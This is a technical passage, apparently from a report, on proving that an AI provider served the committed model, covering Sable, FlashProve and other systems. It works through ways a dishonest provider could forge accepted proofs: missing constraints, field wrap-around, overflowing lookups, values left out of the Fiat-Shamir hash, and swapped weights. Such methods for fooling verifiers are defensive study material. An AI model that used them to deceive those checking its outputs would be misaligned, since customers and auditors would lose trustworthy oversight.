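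Other systems also need public parameters that someone computes from a secret number. The prototypes by Lim and Yong and by Liang and colleagues use commitments of this kind, named KZG after their inventors. In the simplest version, someone picks a secret number $\tau$ and publishes certain multiples of a point $G$ on an elliptic curve, from which nobody can feasibly recover $\tau$. The commitment to a polynomial $f$ is the point $C = f(\tau)G$. To show that $f(r) = v$, the prover sends a point $Q$, and the verifier checks that

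$$C - vG = (\tau - r)\,Q.$$

The published values let the verifier do this without knowing $\tau$. If $v$ is correct, the polynomial $f(X) - v$ is divisible by $X - r$, and the prover can compute $Q$ from the quotient. If $v$ is wrong, there is no such quotient, and the prover can't feasibly find a $Q$ that passes. But a prover that knows $\tau$ can compute a passing $Q$ for any $v$ by dividing $C - vG$ by $\tau - r$, so it can open the weight commitment to any values it likes.

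Lim and Yong's software generates its parameters locally. They consider this adequate for measuring speed but warn that whoever generates the parameters may know the secret. For real use, they call for parameters from an authenticated ceremony. Many people usually contribute randomness in turn, and the secret stays unknown as long as at least one of them deletes their share. *Trusted Setup Verification*, from the blockchain project Citrea, describes how outsiders can recheck such a ceremony. They rebuild the circuit (the equations the parameters are for), check the record of contributions, and compare the result with published hashes. This confirms that the project uses the parameters the ceremony produced, but no check can confirm that a contributor deleted their share. Sable and FlashProve build their commitments from hashes and need no such secret.

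### The specification

The specification defines what counts as a correct reply. Sable's sampling rule, for instance, rounds very small probabilities to zero, so a token less than about 1/8,000 as likely as the top candidate can never appear. This is a reasonable choice, but customers learn of it only by reading the specification. A provider that wrote its own specification could define a function that takes less compute and then prove, correctly, that it had computed that function.

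Someone also has to compare the specification with the program. FlashProve exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean and running code, and Help Net Security reports that its team does not guarantee that the three match. The release includes an interactive visualiser to help people read the Lean statements.

### Faults before the commitment exists

If the prover has a fault, the verifier rejects the proof because the prover's values no longer match the commitment or the constraints. But if the provider makes an error while preparing the weights, the commitment may contain the same error as the prover's copy, in which case the proofs are still valid.

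To prepare a model for Sable, the provider picks a checkpoint (a saved copy of the trained weights), converts it to integers, saves the result, and computes the commitment from it. An employee might pick last month's checkpoint by mistake, the conversion program might scale one matrix by the wrong power of two, or an insider might alter the weights before the conversion. In each case, the prover later loads the same wrong weights that the provider committed to, so every customer receives valid proofs about the wrong model.

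The effect of a random hardware error depends on when it happens. Suppose a memory error turns a weight of 3 into 67. If it affects only the copy that the program is hashing, the saved file is still correct. The prover then loads the correct weight, its claims don't match the commitment, and the provider discovers the problem when its first test proofs fail. If the error happens before the program saves the file, the commitment and the prover both use 67, and no proof will fail because of it.

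Later checks can't catch an error in the commitment, because they rely on it being correct. *VRMaaS* (2026), for example, describes proofs for models that score other models' answers during training. The verifier compares the weight values in a proof with a registered commitment, so it doesn't detect an error already in that commitment.

Testing the replies would reveal a badly damaged model but might miss a small error. Even when Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B works correctly, its top token differs from the original model's at about one position in seven, so one wrong weight could easily go unnoticed.

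### Recomputing the commitment of an open model

If the weights are public, anyone can repeat the preparation. They download the checkpoint from its developer, run the published conversion program with the published random seed and calibration text, and compare the resulting commitment and digest with those in the registry. For Qwen2.5-32B, the conversion takes less than four minutes on one GPU. One honest person can expose a wrong entry this way, so Solberg concludes that a verifier using the registry for an open model needs to trust only the recomputation.

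However, the conversion uses floating-point arithmetic. Solberg got bit-identical models from two runs but warns that other hardware may round rare ties differently. One different weight changes the whole hash, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the registry is wrong. If the registry also publishes the integer weights, people can hash those exactly and compare them with their own conversion, where rounding differences should be rare. For the tables, Solberg removed the problem by using 60-digit arithmetic to recompute every entry close to a rounding boundary.

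The recomputation also depends on which checkpoint people start from. Anthropic tested FlashProve on a 4-bit compressed version of Llama 4 Maverick that, according to Infobae, a third party had published. Someone who recomputes the commitment from that file can check that the two match, but must still decide whether the third party compressed Meta's original correctly.

### Setup proofs and evaluators for closed models

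Outsiders can't recompute the commitment to secret weights, so they have to rely on the provider they distrust to compute it. They also can't confirm that the weights lie in the range that Sable's soundness theorem assumes. Suppose a provider commits to a weight of $2^{30}$ and the model multiplies it by 2. The product is 2,147,483,648 as an ordinary integer, but it wraps around to 16,777,215 in Sable's field, and the rest of the proof uses that number. Solberg's argument that the constraints accept only the correct output then fails.

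A one-time proof that all weights are in range would close this gap. Solberg has not built this proof but estimates that it would take one table lookup per weight, about 33 billion in total. That is less than 5% of the lookups in a single proof for 16,384 tokens.

In FlashProve-Next, the provider publishes a commitment called `model_id` once, with a zero-knowledge setup proof about it. Song defines the model's weights as the only set that the commitment can decode to. For a model with 0.6 billion weights, the setup proof covers 8.67 billion numbers, compared with 5.25 billion for the proof of one reply at the default setting.

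Song assumes that a provider may choose a malicious configuration. Besides the weights, `model_id` fixes the rounding tolerances and a table of how much compute each part of the model takes, which determines how often each part is spot-checked. If the table understated the compute for some layers, the spot checks would seldom reach them. Whoever vouches for a `model_id` therefore has to consider the tolerances and the table as well as the weights.

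A range proof or setup proof concerns the form of the commitment, so a provider could pass it with a smaller model or an older checkpoint. zkLLMPoT instead offers evidence about the weights' origin by certifying the outcome of training. It reports tests on architectures of 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights with synthetic numbers as inputs, so it is far from certifying a commercial model.

An outside evaluator can supply the missing link in two ways. If the provider gives the evaluator access to the weights and to the random values in the hiding commitment, the evaluator can recompute the commitment as for an open model. Otherwise, the evaluator can require an inference proof for every test reply and publish the findings with the commitment. The findings then apply even if the provider picked the wrong checkpoint, because customers get that same model. The findings cover only the behaviour the tests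 brought out, so a model that behaves badly in response to a rare phrase could still pass.

In the second case, the provider must publish its commitment before it learns the test questions. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) uses the example of an insurance company that might switch models after passing an audit. A commitment made during the audit prevents the switch. But in the workflow the paper describes, the company sees the audit data before it commits, so it could train a model specifically to do well on those data.

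### What a registry would have to do

Liang and colleagues give the most demanding role to a registrar, which receives the architecture and weights from the publisher before any request arrives. The registrar checks the model's declared structure and numeric bounds, commits to each table of weights, and publishes an identifier that also covers the number formats and public parameters. They assume that it does this correctly. For a closed model, the registrar would have to either see the secret weights or accept a setup proof instead of doing its own inspection.

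At a minimum, a registry must confirm that an entry comes from the party entitled to the model's name, and show the same entry to everyone. If it showed different commitments to different people, a provider that colluded with it could serve a worse model to selected customers. A public log that only allows additions would make this easier to detect, since customers and evaluators could compare their copies. Websites' security certificates already go into such logs. The customer's program also needs a reliable way to recognise the registry, such as a public key from a separate source.

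Who could run a registry of commitments depends on whom the customer distrusts. If a hosting company serves another developer's model, the customer distrusts the hosting company, so the developer can publish the commitment on its own site. If the developer runs the service itself, the registry should be run by an independent organization, for example a safety institute, a regulator, or an industry body with outside auditors. For open models, any site can host the registry as long as people actually recompute its entries.

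### When the model changes

New weights need a new commitment. Old proofs remain valid for the old commitment, so a provider could keep serving a superseded model and produce proofs that pass against that model's registry entry. The registry must therefore record when each entry starts and ends, and the customer's program must use the current one. Evaluators also have more work, because their results are no longer valid for a modified model, as *AViD Workshop 2026* notes. Comparing the old and new hashes doesn't show whether the provider changed one weight or all of them.

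Providers have to replace some commitments even when the model hasn't changed. According to Solberg, FlashProve's hiding commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of requests. With 24 requests in a batch, that is about 16.5 million requests, after which the provider needs another 39 minutes to make a new commitment. A service with a million requests a day would need one roughly every 16 days. Because each hiding commitment contains fresh random values, outsiders can't tell by comparing two of them whether the weights are the same. The provider would need a proof that the weights match, an evaluator with access to the weights, or new tests each time.

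FlashProve-Next's commitment can be reused indefinitely, but it also covers hidden prompts and sampling rules, so a provider that edits its hidden prompt needs a new `model_id`. Song treats these updates as public events, so customers would see that something had changed but not what it was.

| What the verifier relies on | Who should supply it | What could go wrong if the provider supplies it | Independent check |
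|---|---|---|---|
| Weight commitment | Registry | Valid proofs about another model | Recompute it from open weights; for closed weights, an evaluator's tests or inspection |
| Range or form of closed weights | Provider, with a setup proof | Sums that wrap round and break the guarantee | Verify the setup proof |
| Digest of constants and tables | Registry | The right weights with altered tables | Recompute it from the published program |
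| Tokens of the prompt and reply | Customer's own tokenizer | Missing or inserted text | Convert the tokens back and compare |
| Decoding rule | Customer's request | Replies cut short within the rules | Compare it with the statement |
| Nonce | Customer | A reply picked from many attempts | Generate it locally |
| Verifier program, compiler and machine | Customer or a trusted third party | Acceptance of anything | Review the code; repeat the check with other software and hardware |
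| Hash function | Public standard | Two models under one commitment | Public cryptanalysis |
| Public parameters, in some systems | Ceremony with many contributors | False openings of the commitment | Recheck the ceremony's record |
| Specification | Public document with outside reviewers | Correct proofs of a cheaper function | Read it and compare it with the code |

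## How can a false proof be accepted?

Soundness covers every possible prover, so a bug in the prover can't fully explain why a verifier accepted a false statement. Apart from the tiny chance of error that the theorem allows, something must be wrong on the verifier's side. The constraints may permit a computation that the model would never perform, the protocol may let the prover learn a challenge too early, or the checking program may omit a step. Improving the prover fixes none of these flaws. An honest provider can also trigger them by accident. If a number in its prover overflows in a way that the constraints fail to exclude, the customer accepts a wrong reply.

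### Missing constraints

Cryptographers often call the constraint system a circuit. The circuit must capture the intended model, a requirement that Lim and Yong call the encoding obligation and treat separately from the soundness of the proof system. If the circuit is missing an equation, it can accept computations that don't match the model, even if the proof system is sound.

Suppose that a circuit has to select one of two scores, 5 or 9. The prover supplies a selector $b$, and the circuit computes the selected score as

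$$5(1-b)+9b = 5+4b.$$

This gives 5 for $b = 0$ and 9 for $b = 1$. But modulo 101, $b = 87$ gives 353, which reduces to 50, a score that is not on the list. Adding the equation $b(1-b) = 0$, which only 0 and 1 satisfy, prevents this. A programmer who forgets it will see nothing wrong, because an honest prover always uses 0 or 1 and all its proofs pass. Sable similarly uses several such bits to select entries from long rows of numbers, and Solberg notes that without the extra equations a prover could make the selected value anything.

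Axiom, the company behind OpenVM, describes a bug of this kind in the cryptocurrency Zcash. In June 2026, Zcash disclosed that the circuit for Orchard, one of its pools for private payments, lacked a constraint in the check against double spending. A prover could have spent the same note repeatedly, creating unlimited counterfeit coins in a currency then worth about $8 billion. The flaw had survived testing and audits since Orchard's launch in 2022. A security researcher found it in a targeted review using one of Anthropic's models.

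OpenVM is a proof virtual machine, a system that proves, instruction by instruction, that an ordinary program ran correctly. RISC Zero, another company with such a system, fixed a missing constraint in June 2025. Without that constraint, a prover could treat an instruction's two input registers as the same register, which changes the result of a division, for example.

In machine learning, a circuit may also be loose on purpose. Language models repeatedly normalise rows of numbers, or rescale them to a standard size. This involves a square root, and the system that Lim and Yong use checks the result only approximately. For LayerNorm, a common form of normalisation, it checks a sum and requires the size of the row to lie within an error bound, while for RMSNorm, another common form, it checks only the size. For example, if the model should stretch the row (3, 4), which has length 5, to length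 100, the correct factor is 20. If the check accepts any length from 99 to 101 and the factor has three decimal places, 401 different factors pass.

Lim and Yong acknowledge that they have not proved that every value in their permitted range leads to the same tokens. Their figures for the chance of catching a cheat therefore count only violations of the implemented constraints. A prover that stays inside the range at every step commits no such violation, even if it chose each deviation deliberately. Lim and Yong cite Or Zamir, who constructed networks that compute the same function as the original but let a prover steer the final result through small deviations at each layer. Proving every chunk of the model would not prevent this, since each chunk's proof would still allow deviations within the permitted range.

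Sable avoids this by defining every rounding step exactly, so that each group of constraints accepts only one output, even when there is a tie. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router scores many small sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. Sable's constraints require the router to choose the lower-numbered expert in a tie. Song's tolerance-based check does not specify which tied expert the router must choose. When Song's tests swapped one expert for another on single tokens, the check detected 11.5% of the swaps in Qwen3-30B-A3B-FP8 and 38.0% in gpt-oss-20b. Song attributes the low rates to ties in the router's scores, 4,530 of them in the first model and 360 in the second. A swap between tied experts may do little harm, but the check lets the prover choose which of them to use.

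### Equations that hold only in the field

Modulo 101, 20 times 6 equals 19. An equation can therefore hold in the field and be false for ordinary whole numbers. Suppose that a circuit has to divide 19 by 6 and round down, with the constraints

$$19 = 6q + s, \qquad s \in \{0, 1, \dots, 5\}.$$

The correct answer is $q = 3$ with remainder 1. But $q = 20$ with remainder 0 also satisfies the equation modulo 101, as do the quotients 36, 53, 70 and 87 with suitable remainders. If the circuit also requires $q$ to be at most 15, then $6q + s$ is at most 95, so it never wraps around the modulus and $q = 3$ is the only solution.

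Such bounds matter most in systems like Sable that use a small field for speed. Systems over fields of about 254 bits, such as the one that Lim and Yong use, have far more room. Sable's prime is 2,130,706,433, and Solberg works out for each equation how large the numbers in it can get:

| Quantity in Sable | Upper bound | Share of the prime |
|---|---|---|
| Attention score between two tokens | $2^{22}$ | 0.2% |
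| Sum in an ordinary matrix product | $2^{29}$ | 25% |
| Combined output of the selected experts | $2^{29.6}$ | 38% |
| Sum of attention weights, for up to a million tokens | $2^{30}$ | 50% |
| Comparison that checks a sampled token | $2^{30.6}$ | 76% |
| General rounding step | $2^{30.9}$ | 94% |

These bounds also affect the integer version of the model. When the model averages over earlier tokens, it multiplies attention weights of up to 1,024 by values of up to 127 and adds the products. Over 16,384 tokens, the sum could reach 2,130,706,432, one less than the prime. The sum can also be negative, so a large positive sum and a small negative one could have the same representation in the circuit. Sable's integer version therefore adds the products for at most 4,096 tokens at a time and rounds the partial sums before combining them.

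Even with this much care, bounds are easy to miss. One of Sable's normalisation steps takes the sum of the squares in a row and writes it as a power of two times a number from 16,384 to 65,535, plus a remainder. For instance, the sum 130,050 is 4 times 32,512, plus 2. If a sum is too small for this range, the step multiplies it by a power of two instead. Suppose a prover multiplies 130,050 by 16,384, even though 130,050 is not too small. The product is 2,130,739,200, which is 32,767 more than the prime, so in the field it equals 32,767 and lies in the permitted range. The circuit would then accept two different descriptions of the same row, one of which scales it by the wrong power of two. Solberg's repair adds a table lookup that permits the multiplication only for sums below 65,536.

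Sable had a similar gap during development. In several places the model multiplies a number by a power of two, and the constraints required the result to be in range but didn't bound the number being multiplied. A randomised search found inputs for which the true product was far out of range but its remainder was in range. An honest prover would have aborted on such an input, but a dishonest one could have continued with a meaningless number. Solberg added the missing bound and kept the forged values as a permanent test. In Qwen2.5-32B the gap would have been hard to reach, because this kind of multiplication occurs only when a row has an unusually large exponent.

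OpenVM 1.0 had a bug of the same type, which its developers fixed in 2025. Its circuit splits a program address into four bytes and does arithmetic modulo the prime 2,013,265,921. Four unrestricted bytes can represent numbers up to about 4.3 billion, so an address and that address plus the prime have different bytes but are equal in the field. The circuit was supposed to prevent this by limiting the top byte to six bits, but because of a typing error in a loop, it allowed eight. According to the public record of the vulnerability, CVE-2025-46723, a malicious prover could use this to put a wrong value in a register.

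### Too many table lookups

Sable's table lookups can overflow as well, although each of the numbers in them is small. In the two sums of fractions that the verifier compares, a value $a$ that isn't in the table normally adds a term $1/(Z-a)$ to one side that nothing on the other side can match. But if the prover looks up the same bad value 101 times in a field of 101 elements, the terms add up to

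$$\frac{101}{Z-a} = 0,$$

and the bad value disappears from the check.

In Sable, a prover would need about 2.13 billion copies of the same bad value. A small circuit makes too few lookups for this, but a proof for 16,384 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B makes about $7 \times 10^{11}$, and the copies would take up only about 0.3% of them. Solberg therefore divides the lookups into chunks of at most $2^{30}$, about half the prime, and counts how often each table entry occurs in each chunk separately. No chunk can hold the required number of copies. The prover has to declare which lookups belong to which chunk before it learns $Z$.

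Such a proof has about 670 chunks, but they add little work because the prover can check all the lists against the table in one combined step. The defect depends on the size of the job, so a lookup argument that is sound for a small test model can become unsound when someone runs the same code on a longer conversation.

### Values left out of the hash

The Fiat-Shamir transform works only if each challenge depends on everything it is supposed to test. If a programmer left the claimed product $C$ out of the hash in the matrix example, the prover would learn $r$ before choosing $C$ and could then pick a wrong product that passes.

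A prover can also cheat in a table lookup if it chooses the counts after learning the challenge. Suppose that the table contains 0, 1, 2 and 3, the prover looks up the value 7, and the challenge is $Z = 10$. Modulo 101, the lookup side of the check is $1/(10-7) = 1/3$, which is 34, because 3 times 34 is 102. The prover can claim that the entry 0 occurs 37 times, which makes the table side $37/(10-0) = 37/10$. This is also 34, so the check passes. Sable's prover has to commit to the counts before it learns $Z$. It also prefixes each message with its length before hashing, so that two different sequences of messages can't produce the same string of bytes.

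In April 2022, the security company Trail of Bits published a family of such errors, which it called Frozen Heart. Several teams had independently left public values out of the hash when implementing well-known proof systems, including PlonK and Bulletproofs, which allowed a prover to forge proofs. The fix was to hash the missing values. A follow-up paper, *Weak Fiat-Shamir Attacks on Modern Proof Systems* (Quang Dao, Jim Miller, Opal Wright and Paul Grubbs, 2023), found the same weakness in 36 open-source implementations of 12 proof systems. Papers that introduce proof systems often describe only the interactive version, so programmers have to work out what to hash.

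The mistake keeps recurring. In spring 2025, the developers of the Solana blockchain fixed a program that checks proofs about confidential token transfers. The program's hash left out some components of the proof, so a forger could have created unlimited tokens.

For inference, the hash that determines the challenge must include the reply. Song's prover learns which parts of the computation it has to prove from a hash that includes the complete visible reply, so it can't choose a reply to suit the selection after seeing it. Lim and Yong do not hash the prompt and the reply separately when they select chunks. They always prove the first and last chunks, which tie the prompt and the reply to the committed values. This catches a reply that someone changes after the proof is finished, but the selection of the middle chunks doesn't depend on the text. For audits of a provider that adapts its behaviour,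 they want the auditor to register a session identifier that fixes the request and the reply before any challenge exists.

An error in the analysis can be as damaging as one in the code. For protocols with sampling, Song warns against multiplying the chance that a random selection misses all the bad parts by the number of attempts. This calculation is valid for a protocol with a single challenge. With many rounds, a prover can search until it finds one convenient selection, keep it, and use its remaining computation to search for a lucky challenge in a later round. The designer must therefore make the chance of escape small enough in every round separately. To meet Song's target, that chance must be at most $2^{-106}$ per round. With challenges from a field of about $2^{128}$ elements, one large table lookup would exceed this limit by a factor of about 900, so Song draws them from a field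 of about $2^{192}$ elements.

### Circuits that compute their own challenges

Until recently, cryptographers could hope that the Fiat-Shamir transform, used correctly with a good hash function, was safe for any natural protocol, because the known counterexamples were protocols designed to fail. In January 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov published an attack on a standard protocol in *How to Prove False Statements*. That protocol combines a commitment to the prover's private data with the layer-by-layer protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, usually called GKR.

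GKR begins with a random mixture of the outputs. Suppose, in a simplified version, that a circuit has two outputs $u$ and $v$ and the verifier checks only $u + rv$ for a random $r$. If the prover falsely claims that both outputs are 0, the mixture will almost certainly be nonzero. But $r$ now comes from a hash function, which a circuit can compute. A malicious circuit can recompute the commitment, hash it to obtain $r$, and output $u = -r$ and $v = 1$. The mixture is then $-r + r = 0$, as claimed. From then on the prover follows the protocol honestly, and the verifier accepts a false claim about the output.

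The attack works with any hash function and does not need to break it, so replacing the hash function is no defence. It is consistent with the soundness theorems because they treat the hash as a truly random function, which no circuit can compute, while the attack relies on a circuit that computes the actual hash. The circuit must be large and deep enough to compute both the commitment and the hash, and the attacker must have influence over the circuit. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov also show that for any circuit there is another with exactly the same behaviour for which they can prove a false output, so testing that a circuit behaves correctly is not enough. Someone other than the prover should therefore choose the circuit, and where possible it should be too shallow to compute the hash.

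Sable, DeepProve and Lim and Yong's system all use GKR-type protocols, so the result concerns them, but the direct attack doesn't easily carry over. A customer of Sable gets the circuit from the public specification and checks the constants against a digest, and the circuit performs the steps of a language model, which don't involve hashing. A provider with secret weights has some influence, because the weights determine what the model computes, and a network can in principle imitate many other computations. But the prover commits to the results of the model's table lookups, among other values, before it gets any challenge. To predict its own challenge, a model would have to predict a hash that depends on the prediction. This makes the attack look very difficult, but doesn't prove that it is impossible.

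The danger is greater in a planned extension. Sable's proofs are over 100 megabytes, and Solberg intends to shrink them with a second proof that the verifier accepted the first. The circuit for this second proof has to contain the verifier's hash function, and Solberg has already built that component. This meets the attack's first requirement. The second is that the provider can influence how the circuit is constructed, so security would depend on preventing that.

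### Errors in the checking program

The best historical record of these defects comes from blockchains, which have used short proofs, called SNARKs, for years. *SoK: What Don't We Know?* (Chaliasos et al., 2024) collects 141 vulnerabilities. Of these, 99 were in the circuits, and about 96% of those were missing or insufficient constraints. The other 42 were in the surrounding layers: the tools that translate programs into circuits, the libraries that create and check proofs, and the applications that use them. The counts reflect where people looked as well as where the bugs were, because each application brings a new circuit for auditors to examine, while many applications share the same library. Library errors are rarer, but each one affects everyone who uses the library.

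A disclosure from January 2025 shows how such errors combine. Succinct, which develops the proof virtual machine SP1, reported that its verifier did not check some information the prover supplied about the order of the tables in a proof. It also reported an insufficiently constrained flag in the circuit that combines several proofs into one, and values missing from the Fiat-Shamir hash in a library it shared with other projects. Succinct fixed all three in the next major version.

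Many errors in checking programs come from reading a value from the proof that the verifier should have set itself, such as the number of spot checks. With the strongest encoding that Song uses, committed data that are far from valid pass each spot check with a probability of up to 9/16, so the chance of passing 128 checks is at most about $2^{-106}$. If the prover could reduce the number to four, that chance could be as high as one in ten. Song's verifier therefore rejects any proof with fewer than 72 checks. At 72, the proven bound is only about $2^{-60}$, and a better figure depends on a less certain analysis. The runs with 128 checks don't need that analysis.

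The same principle applies to the choice of what to prove. Lim and Yong's verifier determines for itself which chunks must be proved and requires proofs of exactly those. If it only checked the proofs it received, a prover could leave out the chunk with the false computation and send the rest. Solberg's verifier checks that every part of a proof has the length and shape the protocol prescribes. It also checks that each number is smaller than the prime, because otherwise the same field element would have two representations, which two parts of the program might treat differently.

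When someone finds a defect, any proof that customers have already accepted could be forged. A forged proof looks like any other, so records of past acceptances don't show whether anyone used the defect. If only the checking program was wrong, customers who kept their proofs can check them again with the corrected version. If the circuit lacked a constraint, the old proofs don't show whether that constraint was met, and the provider has to make new ones. When the model's weights are public, anyone can also check the old replies by running the integer version of the model on the stored prompts and comparing the results.

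### Testing with forged proofs

Testing a verifier with invalid input is more important than testing it with valid input, and the tester has to write provers that cheat. Lim and Yong report seven such tests, including a missing chunk proof, an altered commitment, a changed reply and a wrong sampling policy. The verifier rejected the invalid input in all seven.

Besides altering every message in a proof, Solberg's tests include 34 forgeries aimed at the final opening of the committed data and others aimed at individual constraints. In one of the latter, the prover exploits a wrap-around to claim a false scale for the rows that the attention mechanism compares, which changes every token that the small test model generates. The current constraints reject this forgery only because Solberg divided one inequality by four to keep its terms below the prime. In the test for the normalisation step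 described above, Solberg also removes the new bound from both prover and verifier. The forged proof then passes, which confirms that the bound, not some unrelated check, causes the rejection.

Song ran 14 complete cases on Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights. The verifier accepted the one honest proof and rejected all 13 attacks, which included altered weights, weights compressed to four bits, skipped layers, a shortened context, a changed hidden prompt, a changed reply, and a proof with only four spot checks. Song switched off the prover's safeguards so that it would complete proofs of false statements. These runs used 12 random samples of the computation and the reply, whereas the standard setting for this mode uses 153. In separate tests, the verifier rejected 33 forgeries and manipulations that Song wrote with full knowledge of the system's internals.

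One of Song's tests also exposed a gap in the rules. A simulated provider skipped every other layer, which saved 38% of the computation, and filled in zeros so that the remaining matrix products were trivially correct. When Song counted each matrix product separately, only 0.011% of the computation was bad, far below any threshold. Song then changed the accounting so that a bad result also counts against the later steps that depend on it. With three levels of dependence, the share rose to 98.7%.

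Passing all these tests is still much weaker evidence than a theorem, and random corruption is especially poor at finding a missing bound. Suppose that Sable's constraints for dividing by 16 lacked the bound on the quotient. Then 15 wrong quotients would pass, out of the 2.13 billion numbers in the field. A tester who replaced the correct quotient with random numbers would need about 142 million attempts on average to find one, and would probably conclude that the constraint works. An attacker who knows the equation can compute all 15 in a moment. Targeted tests are better, but whoever writes them has to think of the attack first, and someone who overlooked a constraint in the circuit may overlook it again in the tests.

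A theorem covers all provers, but only under its assumptions. One assumption of Song's main theorem is that the software has compiled the constraint system correctly, and most of the bugs in the historical record were in that step. Machine-checked proofs about the circuit can remove part of that assumption, though seldom all of it. According to the Ethereum Foundation, the proofs for SP1's instructions still assume that some lookup tables are correct and that the mechanism connecting the parts of the circuit works.

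## How can the verifier's own code be checked?

A verifier is worth examining closely because every customer depends on it and it is much simpler than a prover. Besides reviewing and testing it, its developers can use a machine-checked proof that it accepts only what it should, whatever file it receives. A computer confirms every step of such a proof. FlashProve's developers have one for one of their two verifiers.

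### FlashProve's three programs

FlashProve's repository contains a prover, a fast C++ verifier for everyday use, and a slow verifier in Lean. Lean is a programming language in which people can also state and prove theorems, so a theorem can be about the same function that the computer runs. For a C++ program, someone has to judge whether the code matches the mathematics.

The team proved in Lean that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. Help Net Security reports that they also proved that the slow verifier, a Lean program, accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. If a programmer had forgotten to compare a proof's top hashes with the weight commitment, the verifier would accept proofs about other models, and this second result would be false and therefore impossible to prove. The Lean program can therefore serve as the reference verifier for judging the fast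 one.

According to Infobae, the C++ verifier has no formal guarantee but agreed with the Lean verifier in every test. The theorems don't cover the actual prover either. Completeness and zero knowledge hold for a program that follows the protocol, and the actual prover might depart from it or crash. According to Song, the soundness and zero-knowledge theorems are for single requests, and the zero-knowledge argument for batches is not yet in Lean.

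Anthropic warns that FlashProve's paper, Lean protocol and running code may not match. If the Lean protocol had a looser rounding rule than the paper, customers who had read only the paper would expect a stricter check than even the Lean verifier performs. If the C++ program made fewer spot checks than the Lean protocol requires, only users of that program would be at risk. Tests can compare the two verifiers, but a person has to compare the paper with the Lean protocol. Ticong notes that the repository is labelled an unmaintained research artifact, so a company that built on it would have to find and fix later defects itself.

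### What a Lean proof rests on

For the circuit that computes $5 + 4b$ and must output 5 or 9, the theorem in Lean would be that for every $b$ modulo 101, if $b(1-b) = 0$, then $5 + 4b$ is 5 or 9. People usually prove such a theorem with short commands, from which Lean generates a long chain of elementary steps. A small program, the *kernel*, checks that each step follows by fixed rules. Without the condition on $b$, the theorem is false, and the kernel would reject every attempt to prove it.

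This check works the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. That matters for FlashProve because ENTER.CO's *FlashProve* reports that Anthropic credits its own model, Claude, with the improvements to the system. Infobae cites Claude's role as the reason the release includes theorem statements that people can audit.

The kernel itself could have a bug. Programmers have written several independent kernels, including one in Rust and one in Lean, and a disagreement between them would expose such a bug. Someone who submits a proof might also tamper with the surrounding Lean environment so that a false theorem appears to pass. *SafeVerify*, an entry in Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, describes a script that guards against this by comparing a submitted file with a trusted specification. The script also checks for extra axioms.

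An *axiom* is a claim that the kernel accepts without proof. If an axiom is false, everything becomes provable. For example, a cryptographer might add the axiom that no two inputs of a certain hash function give the same output, which is false because there are more inputs than outputs, even if nobody can find a matching pair. One could then prove that 0 equals 1, or that a broken verifier is sound. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, so an auditor can find them quickly but must then judge whether they are true.

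In a review for the Ethereum Foundation, Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, did this for the proofs about SP1. The proofs cover the circuits for 62 processor instructions and use four explicit axioms. One of them switches off an optional link between a simulated machine and its host. Two assert that a memory-permission check always succeeds, which is true for SP1 but involves a loop too long for Lean to work through within its limits. The remaining axiom concerns the equation

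$$(r - t)(m - 1) = 0.$$

Here $r$ is 1 if a row of the circuit's table holds a real instruction, $t$ is 1 if the circuit checks that instruction against the loaded program, and $m$ is 1 if SP1's memory protection is on. When $m = 0$, $t$ has to equal $r$, so the circuit checks every real instruction. When $m = 1$, the equation holds for any $t$, so a row can pass even if its instruction isn't in the program. The axiom sets $m$ to 0, so the theorems don't apply to runs with memory protection on.

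Individual theorems also have *hypotheses*, conditions under which they hold. If someone added "$b$ is 0 or 1" as a hypothesis to the theorem about $5 + 4b$, the theorem could be proved even for a broken circuit that lacks the equation $b(1-b) = 0$, and the kernel would accept the proof.

Gunton found that a hypothesis in the formal proofs about SP1 had excluded a real error. One instruction adds a number to a register and jumps to the resulting address. The specification of RISC-V, the type of processor that SP1 imitates, requires the machine to set the last binary digit of the sum to 0, so a sum of 1,005 means a jump to 1,004. SP1 skipped this step and required the address to be divisible by 4, so a program that made this jump had no valid proof. The theorem was true, but it assumed that the sum was divisible by 4 and therefore did not cover this case.

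This error blocks true statements but doesn't let false ones through, and compilers almost never produce such jumps. However, Succinct's announcement of the proofs used the word "correctness", and Gunton points out that the theorems establish only soundness. They show that any row that satisfies the constraints describes a correct step, but not that every correct step has such a row.

SP1's theorems are about equations, but FlashProve's reference verifier is an executable program. Lean's kernel checks the program's definition, and Lean's compiler then turns it into machine code. The compiler replaces some definitions with faster C routines, such as those for arithmetic on large whole numbers. A bug in the compiler or these routines could make the running program accept a file that its definition rejects. Lean also has a command, `native_decide`, that accepts the output of compiled code in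 place of a proof, so a theorem proved with it relies on the compiler being correct. Song's proofs don't use it.

### Errors in the definitions

The kernel cannot check whether a definition means what its author intended. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how Succinct formalized the main theorems about its VEIL system in Lean. VEIL adds zero knowledge to hash-based proof systems, and its security depends on about 30 pages of mathematics that had not been peer reviewed. Claude wrote the proofs largely on its own.

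The work exposed an error in the paper, which claimed that one protocol had perfect zero knowledge, meaning an honest verifier learns nothing. The protocol achieves only statistical zero knowledge, so the verifier may learn a negligible amount. Dalal considers the error unimportant in practice because implementations apply the Fiat-Shamir transform afterwards.

The proofs needed little human attention, since Claude could keep trying until one passed the kernel. Most of the human time went to the definitions and theorem statements, which people had to compare with their intended meaning over dozens of rounds. A full cryptographic protocol can have a thousand lines of them to read. Claude repeatedly swapped the order of "for every" and "there is", which can turn "every lock has a key" into "one key opens every lock". It also defined cheating provers that had less information than a real one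 would have at the same point.

A theorem about Freivalds' check can be true even when the protocol is insecure, if the theorem's definition of a prover leaves out something a real prover knows. Suppose a designer gets the order wrong, so that the verifier reveals the random vector $r$ before the prover sends the product $C$. A real prover can then cheat. But if the Lean definition of a prover gives it no access to $r$, the prover in the theorem still has to choose $C$ without knowing $r$. The bound of 1 in 101 is then a true theorem, and the kernel accepts the proof even though the protocol offers no protection.

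Dalal would now write the definitions by hand and leave only the proofs to an AI. The team found most of the mistakes only after building a page that shows each English theorem beside its Lean version. The formalization took one to two times as much human time as writing the paper, while formalization by hand often takes ten times as long. Dalal doesn't regard the formalization as a substitute for peer review.

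### From the theorem to the running program

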